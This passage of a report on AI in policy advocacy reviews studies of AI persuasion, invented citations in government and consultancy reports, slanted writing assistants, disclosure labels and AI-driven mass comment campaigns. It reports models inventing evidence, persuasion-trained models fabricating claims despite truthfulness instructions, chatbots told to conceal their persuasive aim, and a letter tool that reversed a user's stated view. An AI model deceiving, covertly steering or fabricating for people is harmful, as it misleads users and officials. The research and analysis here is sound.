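Some of the same researchers then compared newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, with five groups of skilled human persuaders. The debaters among them had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win up to £1,000. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 participants, who did not know whether they were talking to a person or an AI.

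| Human persuaders | Their shift in opinion (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The coached debaters could practise against the AI that had beaten them and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier conversations. This narrowed the gap but didn't close it. In a separate experiment, AI also persuaded people to give 14.7 pence more per person, out of a £1 bonus, to Save the Children than canvassers from a professional fundraising firm did.

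The gap did close when the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' speed and average length. The AI normally wrote 294 words per reply in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about 95 seconds. The limits cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12, and its lead over the coached debaters fell to zero, with a margin of error of about 1.7 points either way. Advocates have more time to write a policy brief, so a lobbyist with a free week could also put 37 claims in a document. The AI's advantage may therefore be smaller in written documents than in live conversation, where most of it came from speed and volume.

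Some models were more accurate than the human persuaders, while others were far less accurate. The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did. Participants were also poor judges of accuracy. The share of a persuader's claims that were wrong had almost no correlation (0.05) with whether participants thought their partner had "lied or made things up". The persuasion mostly wore off. Among people surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to an undetectable level.

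The participants in both projects were members of the public in paid online studies, not officials reading a policy draft, and nobody asked them to justify a decision afterwards. An official can take time over a document, pass it to a specialist and compare it with what the other side has sent. A document also persuades less than a conversation. In the 2025 experiments, conversations with two of the models were 41% and 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model, which implies that the message alone moved people by about 7 points. A council member who reads forty letters the night before a vote may be closer to these participants than a committee's research staff are, but nobody has measured the effect on either group.

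The results on accuracy carry over more directly because they concern what the model writes, whoever reads it. An advocacy group might naturally use a prompt such as "make the strongest case, with plenty of evidence", which resembles the prompt that lowered accuracy most. But the researchers checked claims from chats, where a model has to answer quickly, and an assistant that drafts from a library might do better.

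### Keeping the persuasion without the errors

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to be accurate. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o argue for or against a conspiracy theory that the participant was unsure about. When the prompt permitted lying, 22.8% of the model's claims in favour of a theory were false, and belief rose by 11.9 points. When the prompt told it to use only accurate and truthful arguments, the false share fell to 5.9% and belief rose by 4.6 points. The same instruction had no significant effect on the model's success in arguing against the theories, about nine in ten of which were false. So an accuracy instruction should not make an advocacy group much less persuasive unless its case is weak.

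Models also differ in how far they will go in inventing evidence. Costello and colleagues gave four newer models permission to invent evidence while promoting conspiracy theories. Only 3.6% of GPT-5.2's claims were false, largely because it usually argued against the theory, compared with 40.7% for Claude Opus 4.6, 82.1% for Grok 4 and 88.6% for Gemini 3 Pro. These are not ordinary error rates, since the researchers had invited the models to deceive, but they do show that the deceptive Quiet Mornings prompt could produce very different letters depending on the model. Accuracy alone isn't enough, because even the truthful GPT-4o sometimes led people towards a false theory by choosing suggestive facts.

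Instructing a model to be truthful may not be enough once it has been trained to win. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained models to compete for votes in simulated elections. A 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation, and models still produced false claims when instructed to remain truthful.

In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) looked for a training method that avoids this trade-off. They used criminal trials held at London's Old Bailey between 1674 and 1913. Each case comes with a fixed list of evidence, and any factual claim about the case that is not on the list counts as a fabrication. A small language model played the prosecutor and a larger one played a juror. After each exchange the juror stated how likely it was to convict, and the training rewarded the prosecutor for raising that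 number.

During training, the prosecutor model facing a sceptical juror went from inventing about one claim per case to inventing more than six. In the trial of Francis Smith, who killed a man in white clothes during a ghost scare in Hammersmith in 1804, it invented the claim that nobody had reported seeing a phantom that night. The models also invented more claims in tasks they weren't trained on, such as selling a house. They became worse at recognising their own fabrications, and made more mistakes when the researchers asked in the middle of the argument than when they asked separately. Some of the fabrication was therefore unnoticed rather than deliberate. For this reason, an advocacy group should check facts in a new conversation, preferably with a different model from the one that wrote the draft.

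The researchers then added a penalty for misaligned tactics, such as false information, misrepresentation and threats. Leaving out a small term for correct formatting, the reward became:

reward = (belief in guilt at the end − belief at the start) − 0.3 × number of misaligned tactics used

Suppose an invented witness raises the juror's belief by 0.2. Under the original reward the prosecutor gains 0.2, but with the penalty it loses 0.1 overall. But the penalty applies only once per tactic, so a second invented witness adds no further penalty. That may be one reason the penalty reduced coercive tactics more than it reduced false or distorted claims.

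The best results came from combining the penalty with written guidance on acceptable tactics and a few hundred clean example arguments from GPT-5.4-mini. In the two main models, misaligned tactics fell by 72% and 61%, while persuasiveness rose by 31% and 49%. Training for persuasion alone had raised persuasiveness by about three-quarters in one model and more than doubled it in the other, so the cleaner models missed much of the possible gain. Without the penalty, the guidance and clean examples helped at first, but much of the benefit disappeared as training went on. Models taught to detect fabrications became nearly perfect at it but used misaligned tactics about as often as before.

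These results come from small models and a simulated juror. The same model played the juror and identified the prosecutor's tactics, so any blind spot would affect both the reward and the penalty. The most useful finding for a sponsor is that it has to include accuracy in whatever it rewards. If volunteers rate drafts only on how convincing they are, training may override an instruction to be truthful.

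### Sources that don't exist

Citations follow a regular form, with surnames, a title, a journal and a year, so a model trained on millions of them can produce a convincing one for a publication that does not exist. The invented citation often names someone who works on the subject, which makes it look right to a reader who knows the field slightly.

Deloitte's 2025 report for the Australian government is the clearest documented case because the firm explained what happened. The employment department had hired Deloitte to review the system that enforces welfare recipients' obligations. In a letter to the Department of Finance, Deloitte (2025) wrote that its staff had used AI tools just before publication to shorten a summary of a court case and to complete and format citations. The tools introduced errors even though staff had given them a full list of sources, and the firm's review missed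 some of those errors.

A newspaper asked Deloitte about four works by three legal scholars cited in its report. The employment department, DEWR, later released correspondence showing that a welfare academic had raised the concerns and that the reference to one doubtful book included page numbers, 47–9. According to Fortune (2025), the report also contained a fabricated quotation from a federal court judgment. Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at Sydney University, said he had alerted the media to the fabricated references. In September the firm wrote that staff had reviewed the AI output in line with its policies, but in its October apology to the department, Deloitte (2025) accepted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed".

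In this account, staff asked an AI to tidy the footnotes, and nobody asked it to find evidence. A volunteer at Quiet Mornings would probably consider tidying footnotes the safest job to hand over. This is a reason to check the references after the last edit, however minor that edit seems.

In the other prominent cases, people have inferred AI use from the kind of errors. The US government's "Make America Healthy Again" report of May 2025 was meant to give health policy a common scientific basis. Reporters at the news site NOTUS found that it cited seven studies that did not exist. Tuquero (2025), of the fact-checking site PolitiFact, also describes real papers that the report mischaracterised. Some references contained the term "oaicite", which Law360 describes as a marker of OpenAI's involvement in generating citations. This is strong evidence that someone used ChatGPT or a similar tool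 on the references, though it doesn't establish who wrote the rest. Ivan Oransky, a co-founder of Retraction Watch, which tracks withdrawn scientific papers, told Law360 that it was impossible to know definitively. The White House called the problems "formatting issues" and declined to say whether anyone had used AI (Kennard and Manto, 2025, *'Make America Healthy Again' Report Cites Nonexistent Studies*).

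A similar case reached a court in 2026. In June the US Department of Health and Human Services told organisations seeking teen pregnancy prevention grants that they must teach "body literacy", and gave seven citations in support. Kate Talmor, a lawyer for the groups that sued, looked up each one. According to Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026), she reported in a sworn declaration that two articles appeared not to exist and that three others had real authors but had never appeared in the journals named. She also found the articles that the department might have meant, but they did not support its claims. One, which the department had cited on adolescents' decisions, measured sexually transmitted infections among adults with several partners.

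In his opinion of 19 August, Judge Christopher Cooper called such errors "a hallmark of AI-generated citations", which is an inference, not a finding that the department used AI. His *Order on Plaintiffs' Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (Cooper, 2026) largely stopped the department from applying the policy while the case continues. Techdirt's *Court Tells HHS To Stop Using AI To Cite Fake Studies* reports that he also considered the changes "likely arbitrary and capricious" and found that the government had not given enough evidence for them.

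The closest parallel to advocacy drafting comes from the Australian Parliament, where research documents sent to parliamentarians inform committees about expert opinion and the recommendations of citizens' groups. Pieuvre's *Des documents gouvernementaux qui citent des études inventées par l'IA* (2026) summarises an investigation by The Guardian, which found that at least 39 of these documents misstated research or invented references. Pieuvre attributes the errors to AI. An error rate can't be calculated without the total number of documents.

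Consultancies have had the same problem elsewhere. Paoli (2025), in *Deloitte allegedly cited AI-generated research in a million-dollar report*, describes a health staffing plan for a Canadian province that cited fake studies under real researchers' names. The use of AI in that plan is still only alleged. KPMG withdrew a report on AI in June 2026 after UBS, Britain's National Health Service and others said that its claims about them were untrue. GPTZero, a company that sells AI detection, blamed AI for the errors, according to Constantin (2026) in *KPMG pulled its AI report*.

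None of these reports shows a mission-tuned assistant making the error. They come from government departments, consultancies and various people writing to Parliament, and most involve a general chatbot or an unknown tool. But a campaign prompt does nothing to prevent the same mistake, and an advocate who already believes the claim has less reason to look up the source. Readers who caught the errors often had a particular reason to look. One was a specialist who knew the literature, another was a lawyer who was suing, and others were organisations that found false statements about themselves. A letter from Quiet Mornings to a city council may never have such a reader.

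### Checking a source

Checking a citation properly means finding out whether the source exists, supports the claim, and is representative of the research. People often stop after the first step because it is the easiest. A volunteer can do this step by searching for the exact title, then comparing the authors, journal and year with the publisher's page. Software can do most of this too.

It is tempting to check only a few references. Suppose a brief has 20 citations, two of them invented, and a volunteer checks five at random. She misses both if they are among the 15 she left out:

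chance of missing both = 15/20 × 14/19 ≈ 0.55

She is more likely than not to conclude that the references are fine. Even if she checks ten, she misses both about 24% of the time. For a short brief, it makes more sense to check them all.

Finding the paper that a faulty citation was meant to name can also create false confidence. If the health department had noticed that three of its citations named the wrong journals, it could have corrected them in minutes, but the real articles still would not have supported the policy. After the NOTUS story, the White House posted a new version of its health report. Kennard and Manto write that it replaced five of the seven fabricated citations with different references and two with real studies by the same authors. PolitiFact found that the new sources backed the report's findings, and that some of the wording had changed too. Even so, if a report's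 writers can replace a source with an unrelated one and keep the conclusion, they probably did not base the conclusion on the original source.

Someone has to read a source to find out whether it supports a claim. In a test by animal advocates for Faunalytics' *AI Model Selection*, two researchers gave eight AI tools the same request for a report on vegan diets for dogs, and one of the researchers, an expert on the subject, judged the accuracy of the results. The expert found one clear error, a citation by Kompas AI of a "seven-year study by Dodd". Dodd and colleagues had written a review paper, and no seven-year study appears in it. A volunteer who checked only that the paper existed would have found it and accepted the citation. The researchers doubted that people would go through every paper an AI tool had consulted.

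Retrieval reduces the risk of invented sources but does less to ensure that a cited passage supports the sentence citing it, as Truth Search's unrelated citations showed. A second model can compare each claim with its source, and the 0.84 correlation with professional fact-checkers suggests that this check is useful for sorting claims. It would still pass some unsupported claims, so a person should read the sources behind the claims the argument depends on.

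To find out whether the sources are representative, the volunteer has to search separately for the studies that the draft leaves out.

Error rates from research are a poor guide to how often a particular assistant will get citations wrong. The 19% inaccuracy rate in the 2025 persuasion experiments is for claims made in conversation, not for citations. A test in early 2025 found one error among eight tools, but it used a single question, which is too little to generalise from. An advocacy group can get a more relevant figure by checking every citation in its own recent drafts. Even if 50 citations in a row are correct, the true error rate could plausibly be as high as about 6%.

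Quiet Mornings could also make checking easier for the official by attaching a list of the exact passage behind each citation. An aide could compare each passage with the claim in a few seconds, then search for the passage to confirm it is real. The volunteer who compiles the list would have to open every source and would probably find most of the errors before the letter went out.

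## How the slant affects users and readers, and what disclosure changes

An official who checks a letter's references can confirm that the sources are real, but not whether the resident who signed it held its opinion before an assistant suggested it. In experiments, people who write with a slanted assistant tend to argue its side and, to a smaller degree, come to agree with it, and few of them notice. Readers' opinions also shift. Telling readers that AI wrote the message barely changes the size of that shift, while a notice that quoted the AI's instructions cut it by half, so it matters which facts a sponsor discloses.

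### Writing with an opinionated assistant

Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 Americans to answer a mock Reddit post on whether social media is good for society. About a third wrote unaided. The others had a GPT-3 autocomplete tool that offered to continue their text whenever they paused. For half of these writers, a hidden instruction told the model to explain why social media is good, and for the other half, why it is bad. GPT-3 tended to follow whatever the writer had already argued, so the researchers inserted a second hidden instruction before the writer's latest sentence to keep each suggestion on the assigned side.

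Separate judges then labelled the finished sentences. Unaided writers argued that social media is good in 28% of their sentences and bad in 38%. Writers with an assistant were about twice as likely as unaided ones to argue the assistant's side, whether it was favourable or critical. Laziness explains only part of this. Participants wrote 63% of their sentences themselves and accepted 11.5% whole from the assistant. The shift was largest among people who rushed, but those who spent four to six minutes on a five-sentence post still leaned towards the assistant's side.

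Participants' own views shifted less than their text did. In a survey afterwards, 45% of people who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, against 35% of those who had written alone. The critical assistant shifted views by a similar amount in the other direction. When the assistant's suggestions contradicted the writer's opinion, 30% of writers noticed that they were unbalanced, compared with only 10% when the suggestions matched it. An advocate using a tool built for her own movement gets suggestions that match her opinion, so she is poorly placed to spot their slant.

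Jakesch and colleagues chose a strong slant and a subject on which few people have fixed opinions, and they asked for participants' own views only after the writing. A later study by some of the same researchers also asked for views beforehand. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes its two experiments, with 2,582 participants in total. In the first, people wrote about standardised testing in education with suggestions that favoured it. On a five-point scale, they ended up nearly half a point closer to the assistant's position than people who wrote alone. Another group read the same arguments as a list before writing and shifted less, so new information can't be the whole explanation. About 30% of the assistant's users accepted none of its words, and they shifted too.

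In the second experiment, the researchers recorded 1,097 people's opinions weeks before asking them to write about the death penalty, voting rights for felons, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The opinions of those with a slanted assistant shifted towards its side, while the opinions of those without one did not. The researchers warned some people about the bias beforehand and explained it to others afterwards, but neither reduced the shift.

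Reports differ on what the warning said. Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* likens it to the standard notice that ChatGPT can make mistakes, which would be a weak test of disclosure. But Sterling Williams-Ceci, the study's lead author, told Dolan that it alerted people to a bias in the suggestions. Her account is more direct, and it counts against relying on a short disclaimer to protect users. According to Science News, roughly three-quarters of the people with AI help called its suggestions "reasonable and balanced".

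Nobody has established why writing has this effect. Williams-Ceci mentions several possibilities, including that people adjust their opinions to fit what they have just written, or that the assistant's points are the freshest in their minds. *Reactive Writers* (2026) reports that people writing with an opinionated assistant stopped searching their memories for something to say and instead evaluated and built on what it offered. A resident who wants to describe her own mornings may spend the time sorting through the sponsor's arguments.

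A different kind of notice may at least change behaviour. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) reports that people relied less on a writing assistant when researchers framed it as having values. But a writer who relies less on an assistant may still change their opinion, like the people whose views shifted even though they rejected every suggestion.

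The slant changes little for the volunteers at Quiet Mornings, who already want blowers banned. It matters more if the group puts its assistant on a public page and invites residents to write to the council. A resident who only wanted the blowers silent before eight in the morning might finish with a letter demanding a ban, and sincerely agree with it. The council would count her as independent support, although the group's tool had helped form her opinion.

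The resident wouldn't necessarily do better with a general assistant. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) found that heavy use of a language model led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on the question they were meant to answer. Models told to correct only the grammar still changed the meaning of essays significantly. *AI tools can quietly shift your opinions* (Mehrotra, 2026) reports on another study, in which AI tools nudged social media posts towards one side of a debate even when told to preserve the meaning. So she might paste in an angry complaint and get back a mild request for clarification.

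Effects measured in a single paid session may also not accumulate in ordinary life. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026), a field experiment, reports its result in its title, which is a good reason not to predict from the half-point shifts above that many people will change their political views. But a person can write a letter to the council in one sitting, and the council will have received it even if the writer no longer agrees with it two months later.

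### A partisan model and a city budget

Fisher, Feng and colleagues (2024) included a task closer to an official's work in *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making*. They recruited 150 Republicans and 149 Democrats and let them chat freely with GPT-3.5. Hidden instructions made the model liberal for some, conservative for others and neutral for the rest. In one task, participants asked it about subjects few of them knew, such as covenant marriage, a form of marriage that is harder to dissolve. In the other, each participant played a city mayor dividing the remaining funds between public safety, education, veterans' services and welfare. Participants submitted a first budget, discussed it with the model and then revised it.

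The revised budgets moved towards the model's politics. Democrats who had talked to the conservative model cut education by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised funding for veterans by 5.5. Republicans who had talked to the liberal model cut public safety by 6.6 points and raised education by 5.0. According to the paper's discussion section, models sharing a participant's politics caused even stronger shifts, but the largest changes in these budget figures came from models with opposing politics.

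Opinions on the obscure subjects also moved, except that the liberal model raised support for the liberal positions no more than the neutral model did. This was because the neutral model had already moved both parties toward those positions. Even an unslanted tool may therefore change the opinion of an official who switches to it.

The slant was hard to see because the models used similar rhetorical techniques in similar proportions. They differed in which aspects of the budget they brought up. The conservative model's arguments were about citizens' safety and veterans' sacrifices, and the liberal model's were about fairness and vulnerable residents, all proper things for a mayor to consider. Even so, 54% of the people with a slanted model recognised that it was biased, and they seemed to be influenced as much as those who didn't. That comparison is weak because the groups were small and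 the researchers asked about bias only after the conversation.

Knowing more about AI may help a little. Participants who rated their own knowledge of AI above the general population's were less swayed in one comparison, Democrats discussing conservative subjects. Two results from the budget task were in the same direction but borderline. People who know about AI differ from others in many respects, and Fisher and colleagues treat the finding as an idea to test. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) supports the idea, reporting a benefit from a small amount of teaching. A council could reasonably spend an hour training its aides on how these assistants work, though nobody has shown that this would protect someone who is drafting with one.

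### What labels do to readers

The official who reads the finished letter never sees the assistant's suggestions. The usual proposal for protecting her is to label the text as AI-written. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (Gallegos, Shani and colleagues, 2026) tested such labels on 1,601 Americans, using AI-written messages in favour of four little-discussed policies, such as letting colleges pay student-athletes. Participants were told that an expert AI model had written the message, told that a human policy expert had written it, or shown no author.

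The messages raised support by an average of 9.7 points out of 100. The increase with the AI label differed from the increase with no label by an estimated 0.1 points, with a margin of about 1.8 either way, so the label could still have a small effect. The label also made no significant difference to how accurate people thought the messages were. Older participants were a partial exception and reacted worse to the AI label than to the human one. The researchers had corrected the messages' factual errors by hand and called the AI an "expert", so a blunter label on a less accurate message might have a larger effect.

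Earlier results looked less favourable to AI, mostly because they measured how people rated the argument or its source, not whether it persuaded them. Noels and colleagues describe several experiments in which people judged an argument to be weaker, or its source less competent, when the label said AI. In one of them, the same people were just as willing to use or share the advice. Readers can think less of a source and still be persuaded by it. In an exception from the same survey, people who didn't know the source were more willing to act on legal advice from a language model than from a lawyer, and labelling removed the model's advantage.

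*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) compared showing users an AI label with showing them both the label and the chatbot's instructions. In July 2026, 1,500 British adults each talked with a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies, using the fact-heavy prompt that had been the most persuasive in the 2025 experiments by Hackenburg's team. Opinion moved 12.6 points among people who saw no notice and 13.1 points among those who saw a prominent AI label before and during the chat. It moved only 6.3 points among those who saw the same label and the chatbot's actual instructions, which included the side it would take, its method and an order to hide its persuasive goal.

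The plain label added little, because 98 to 99% of people in every group knew they were talking to an AI. Nearly 30% of those who saw no label remembered seeing one. People who saw the quoted instructions learned something new, and they argued back more. They also judged the campaign's methods less acceptable and favoured stronger penalties against it.

Revealing the slant may not have caused this result. The researchers had told all three groups that the chatbot was outreach from a campaign promoting the policy, so everyone already had some idea which side it was on. The third group also learned that the campaign had ordered its chatbot to conceal what it was doing, which is a good reason for distrust. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr say that their design can't separate the effects of the notice's parts. Publishing a prompt that contains no order to conceal, such as the honest Quiet Mornings prompt,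 might hurt its sponsor less.

In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) tested whether warning people about a chatbot's political slant makes it less persuasive. They had ChatGPT try to talk 2,144 Americans out of economic beliefs that most academic economists reject, such as the belief that tax cuts pay for themselves. Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources on the other party's side. Agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a 0-to-4 scale among participants who saw no message, and by 0.93 among those who read the plain warning. It fell by 0.86 with a stronger warning that included a photograph of OpenAI's chief executive with a politician from the opposing party. The two warnings reduced ChatGPT's persuasive effect by 23% and 28%. A milder message, that AI models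 have biases of no particular direction and that companies try to correct them, did not have the same effect.

These warnings worked in conversation, but the warning in the autocomplete study failed. The studies differ in too many ways to be sure why. One plausible explanation is that people can argue with a chatbot's reply more easily than with a sentence they are in the middle of writing. The people who got the strong warning did write more and argue more.

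No experiment cited here tested disclosure of the sponsor's name alone, and none tested officials. An official may care about the sponsor for reasons that a persuasion score doesn't measure. For example, legislators heard an expert on the asbestos bill without learning of his role at ALEC. They had reason to complain whether or not his testimony changed any votes.

### Four disclosures for three audiences

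A sponsor can disclose that it used AI, what the tool was tuned to favour, who paid, or what evidence the draft leaves out. The user, the official and the public each need different parts of this information.

| Worry | Who has it | What to disclose |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant is steering my letter | User | What the tool favours |
| Nobody checked these citations | Official | That AI was used, and what a person checked |
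| This resident is repeating a campaign's views | Official | What the tool favours, and who paid for it |
| Someone will profit from this rule | Official and public | Who paid |
| Other studies found the opposite | Official and public | What evidence the draft leaves out |

The AI notice appears only once in the table, where it might prompt an aide to look for invented sources. To know where to start, she would also need a statement of what a person has checked.

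A tool's slant matters most when the sponsor's name isn't on the document. If a resident writes to the council using the assistant on Quiet Mornings' page, her letter needs a note that the group favours a ban, since the council would otherwise take every argument in it as hers. A letter from the group itself asking for a ban hardly needs one. The resident can disclose the slant only if she knows about it, so the page has to tell her before she starts typing, as Faunalytics does for users of the Lens. Because the warning in the autocomplete study worked so poorly, the group could also ask her to write down what she wants from the council before the assistant offers anything. Mor Naaman, who co-wrote that study, told Science News that he writes down his own thoughts before turning to AI.

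Describing a slant accurately is harder than admitting to one, especially when fine-tuning produced it. At a conference at the Hoover Institution in March 2025, several participants expected a market of models with different political values and suggested that companies measure each model's slant and show users a menu. They accepted that this could produce echo chambers but preferred it to a few companies choosing everyone's politics. Such a menu would work better for left-right slant than for slant on a narrow issue such as leaf blowers, since no standard test would reveal a bias against petrol engines. Brookings cites a simpler proposal by Stanford researchers to label slanted output as non-neutral.

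The public needs the sponsor's name in the public file, where journalists and opponents can find it. If Quiet Mornings tells only the council's clerk that a maker of battery-powered blowers gave it money, the landscapers can't raise the funding at the hearing. The public also has an interest in how officials themselves use these tools. Participants given DiGiuseppe and Robison's stronger warning were less supportive of politicians using AI to gather information on policy.

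### A disclosure for Quiet Mornings

The group could put this at the top of its comment to the council:

> Quiet Mornings, a residents' group funded by local donations, wrote this comment with an AI assistant set up to argue for a ban on petrol leaf blowers. A volunteer read every source cited here. Of the ten studies we found on whether bans improve health, three found a benefit and seven did not. All ten are in the attached list.

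The opening names the group and describes its funding as "local donations", which must be a complete description. If the battery-blower company had paid for the assistant or for the volunteers' time, the opening would need to name the company, because a councillor would read the same arguments differently knowing that.

She would learn almost nothing from "An AI assistant" alone. The words after it let her infer what the assistant looked for and what it might have skipped. They do the group little harm, because the comment asks for a ban anyway. Earlier research that Rauchfleisch and Jungherr cite found that disclosure adds little where the intent to persuade is already obvious. If that holds for officials, groups that pose as neutral have more to lose from this sentence than open advocates do.

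In the sentence about the volunteer, the group claims that she read every source. That is more specific than "reviewed by a human," which could mean that someone skimmed the draft, and an aide can test it by asking her about any of the sources. The group should leave the sentence out if nobody did the reading.

The count of studies helps the official more than any other part, because without it she can't tell how much the group left out.

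The comment doesn't need to name the model or reproduce the prompt, since few officials would want the extra length. Quiet Mornings could post both on its website. A resident who used the group's page would need a different note, perhaps: "I wrote this with a tool from Quiet Mornings, which wants a ban. The account of my night shifts is my own."

### The case against mandatory labels

A rule that every AI-assisted comment must carry a label is harder to defend than a voluntary note, because it could hurt some of the people public comment is meant to reach. For example, a self-employed gardener who opposes the leaf-blower ban, and whose first language is Spanish, might explain her costs to a chatbot and have it turn them into a clear page of English. If that page carries a label, some councillors may assume that a machine made up her argument. The landscapers' association can pay a lawyer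 to write its comment and needs no label. People with dyslexia or little schooling would face the same suspicion as the gardener for using the kind of help that wealthier commenters have always paid for.

This is a fair concern because there is evidence that labels lower people's opinion of a source, even if their views on the policy move as much as before. Leaving the label off doesn't remove every penalty, though. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) argues that AI assistance itself changes how readers see the writer and her opinions.

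A rule could exempt translation, spelling and grammar. That would exempt the gardener, but the boundary is blurry because even grammar edits can change what a text means. It would be better to require organisations to disclose when they supply text or a drafting tool for others to send to government, whether a person or a machine produced the words. The gardener would then have nothing to disclose, while the association would have to put its name to the lawyer's draft and to any letters it wrote for its members. Such a rule would also have covered the 72 copied bills that Thomas Murt sponsored without knowing where they came from, which an AI label would have missed.

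Labels can also lead people to dismiss good arguments. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, ChatGPT had instructions to stay truthful and was defending the view of most economists. A few lines about its supposed politics still cut the share of people who completely reversed a mistaken belief from 34% to 22%. An opponent could likewise use a slant label to avoid answering a comment that is right.

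Some discounting is justified. People generally underestimate how much a sender has left out, so a reader who becomes more sceptical of a slanted source may be correcting a mistake. But a statement of slant alone lowers her trust in honest and selective advocates by the same amount. She can tell them apart if she also has a list of all the studies. This is a reason to disclose the evidence along with the slant, and not to judge the argument by the slant label alone. In an experiment by Gallegos and colleagues, a plain AI label hardly changed anyone's mind, which suggests that it carries less of this risk.

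The weakness of the plain label will get worse as more people use AI. Abdulhai and colleagues put the number of people who use language models each week at more than a billion. Suppose that one letter in ten to a council comes from a campaign whose supporters never read what they sent, and that all of these letters carry an AI label. If 20% of the other letters carry it too, the chance that a labelled letter is one of the unread ones is:

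0.10 / (0.10 + 0.20 × 0.90) ≈ 36%

That is a useful warning, but if 95% of the other letters carry the label, the chance falls to about 10%, which is what the official would have guessed without it. By then she will probably have stopped looking at the label. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr warn that even their more informative notice might lose its effect as people get used to it.

Even when every writer uses AI, letters will still differ in their sponsors, slants and missing studies, so disclosing these can stay useful for longer than disclosing AI use. The remaining objection is that dishonest groups will lie while honest ones comply. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr concede that a notice of intent depends on the sponsor's honesty, and conclude that such notices should be binding and open to audit. An investigator can follow a payment, ask for the saved prompt or repeat a literature search. It is much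 harder to establish whether a resident used a chatbot at home, and the council has less reason to ask.

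## How one draft becomes thousands of public comments

If Quiet Mornings puts its assistant on a public page, each resident can use it to send the council a letter. A campaign with more money can contact half a million people, offer them a draft and deliver 20,000 messages to a regulator. Either campaign is mobilising people if those named on the messages saw the text and chose to send it. It is impersonating people if it uses the name of someone who did not agree to the message or does not exist. Officials can seldom tell the difference by reading the messages, and asking the supposed senders may not help, because most never reply.

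### Where consent can fail

Organisers ran mass comment campaigns long before language models existed, and the steps have changed little. A sponsor chooses the aim. A firm contacts people from a list, gives them an argument and sends them to a web page with a draft. Software can then vary the wording for each person, who presses a button to send the message under their own name. CiviClick, a Washington DC company that sells such software, advertises an AI message generator that randomises the text, self-filling web forms and targeting tools, according to Wilkins in *Barrage of Emails From AI Politics Platform Defeats Clean Air Initiative*. Varying the text may keep officials from noticing that the letters were organised, which identical wording would reveal.

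| Step | What the campaign does | How consent can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Sponsor | Chooses the aim and pays | The person doesn't know who is asking |
| Contact list | Decides whom to approach | She signed up for something else |
| Supplied argument | Gives her a reason to write | The page misdescribes the proposal |
| Variation | Rewrites the draft for her | The draft adds a view or experience that isn't hers |
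| Submission | Sends the message under her name | She never saw the final text, or never pressed the button |

In August 2026 a new nonprofit called Neighbors for Strong Communities texted Californians about the merger of two entertainment companies, Paramount and Warner Bros. Discovery. The group asked them to write to the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who had sued to block the deal, and warned that Paramount might leave California and take thousands of jobs with it. Rachel Antell, an archival producer who opposed the merger, tried the group's letter tool and described the result in The Contrarian. She typed 14 words thanking Bonta for working to block the merger. The tool wrote a letter in her name that urged him to drop his opposition and described a time "when finding consistent work felt impossible", though she had never mentioned such a time.

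Antell still had to press Send, so a careful user would have caught the reversal. She was testing the tool, and one test can't show how often it changed what people wrote. In *Before Astroturfing for Paramount, Did This Firm Flack for Flock?* (2026), Antell reports that Tanner Kelly, the group's spokesperson and the founder of the company that supplied the software, told her she had found "something that should not have happened" and that the group had strengthened its safeguards. By then the group had closed the survey that produced the letters. Antell asked the group to check its earlier letters and warn the people who had used the tool, but its website had no warning when she wrote the article.

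Kelly denies astroturfing, which means making an organised or paid campaign look like spontaneous public opinion. In The Intercept's *This Mysterious “Astroturf” Group Popped Up to Defend the Paramount Merger* (2026), he pointed to "hundreds of real people" in the campaign and said it operated independently of Paramount. He declined to name the group's funders. The people may well be real and worried about their jobs, but Bonta's office can't tell from their letters who started the campaign or which of the hardships they describe really happened.

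The same group had worked in Knoxville, Tennessee, a month earlier. Ashley Smith, a mother of four, received a text asking her to support licence-plate cameras made by the company Flock. *Facing Outraged Residents, Flock Got Help From Group That Uses AI* (Sledge, 2026) reports that she noticed the group would supply an email for local officials only if she said she was in favour. Helping only one's own side is normal advocacy, and Quiet Mornings would do it too. The stronger complaint is that the text revealed little about the group's partnership with Flock, though the group says it designed and managed the campaign independently. Smith wrote her own email against the cameras, and in August the county commission voted to cancel the contract.

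### The 2017 docket and Weiss's test

The best-known flood of fake comments predates modern language models. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from favouring certain traffic. It received about 22 million comments, 17 million of which supported repeal. Simple search-and-replace software generated most of the comments by swapping a few words in the same text each time, according to Route Fifty's *Could bots drive public policy?*. After researchers removed the likely fakes, about 800,000 comments remained, and the vast majority supported net neutrality, as many as 99% in some analyses.

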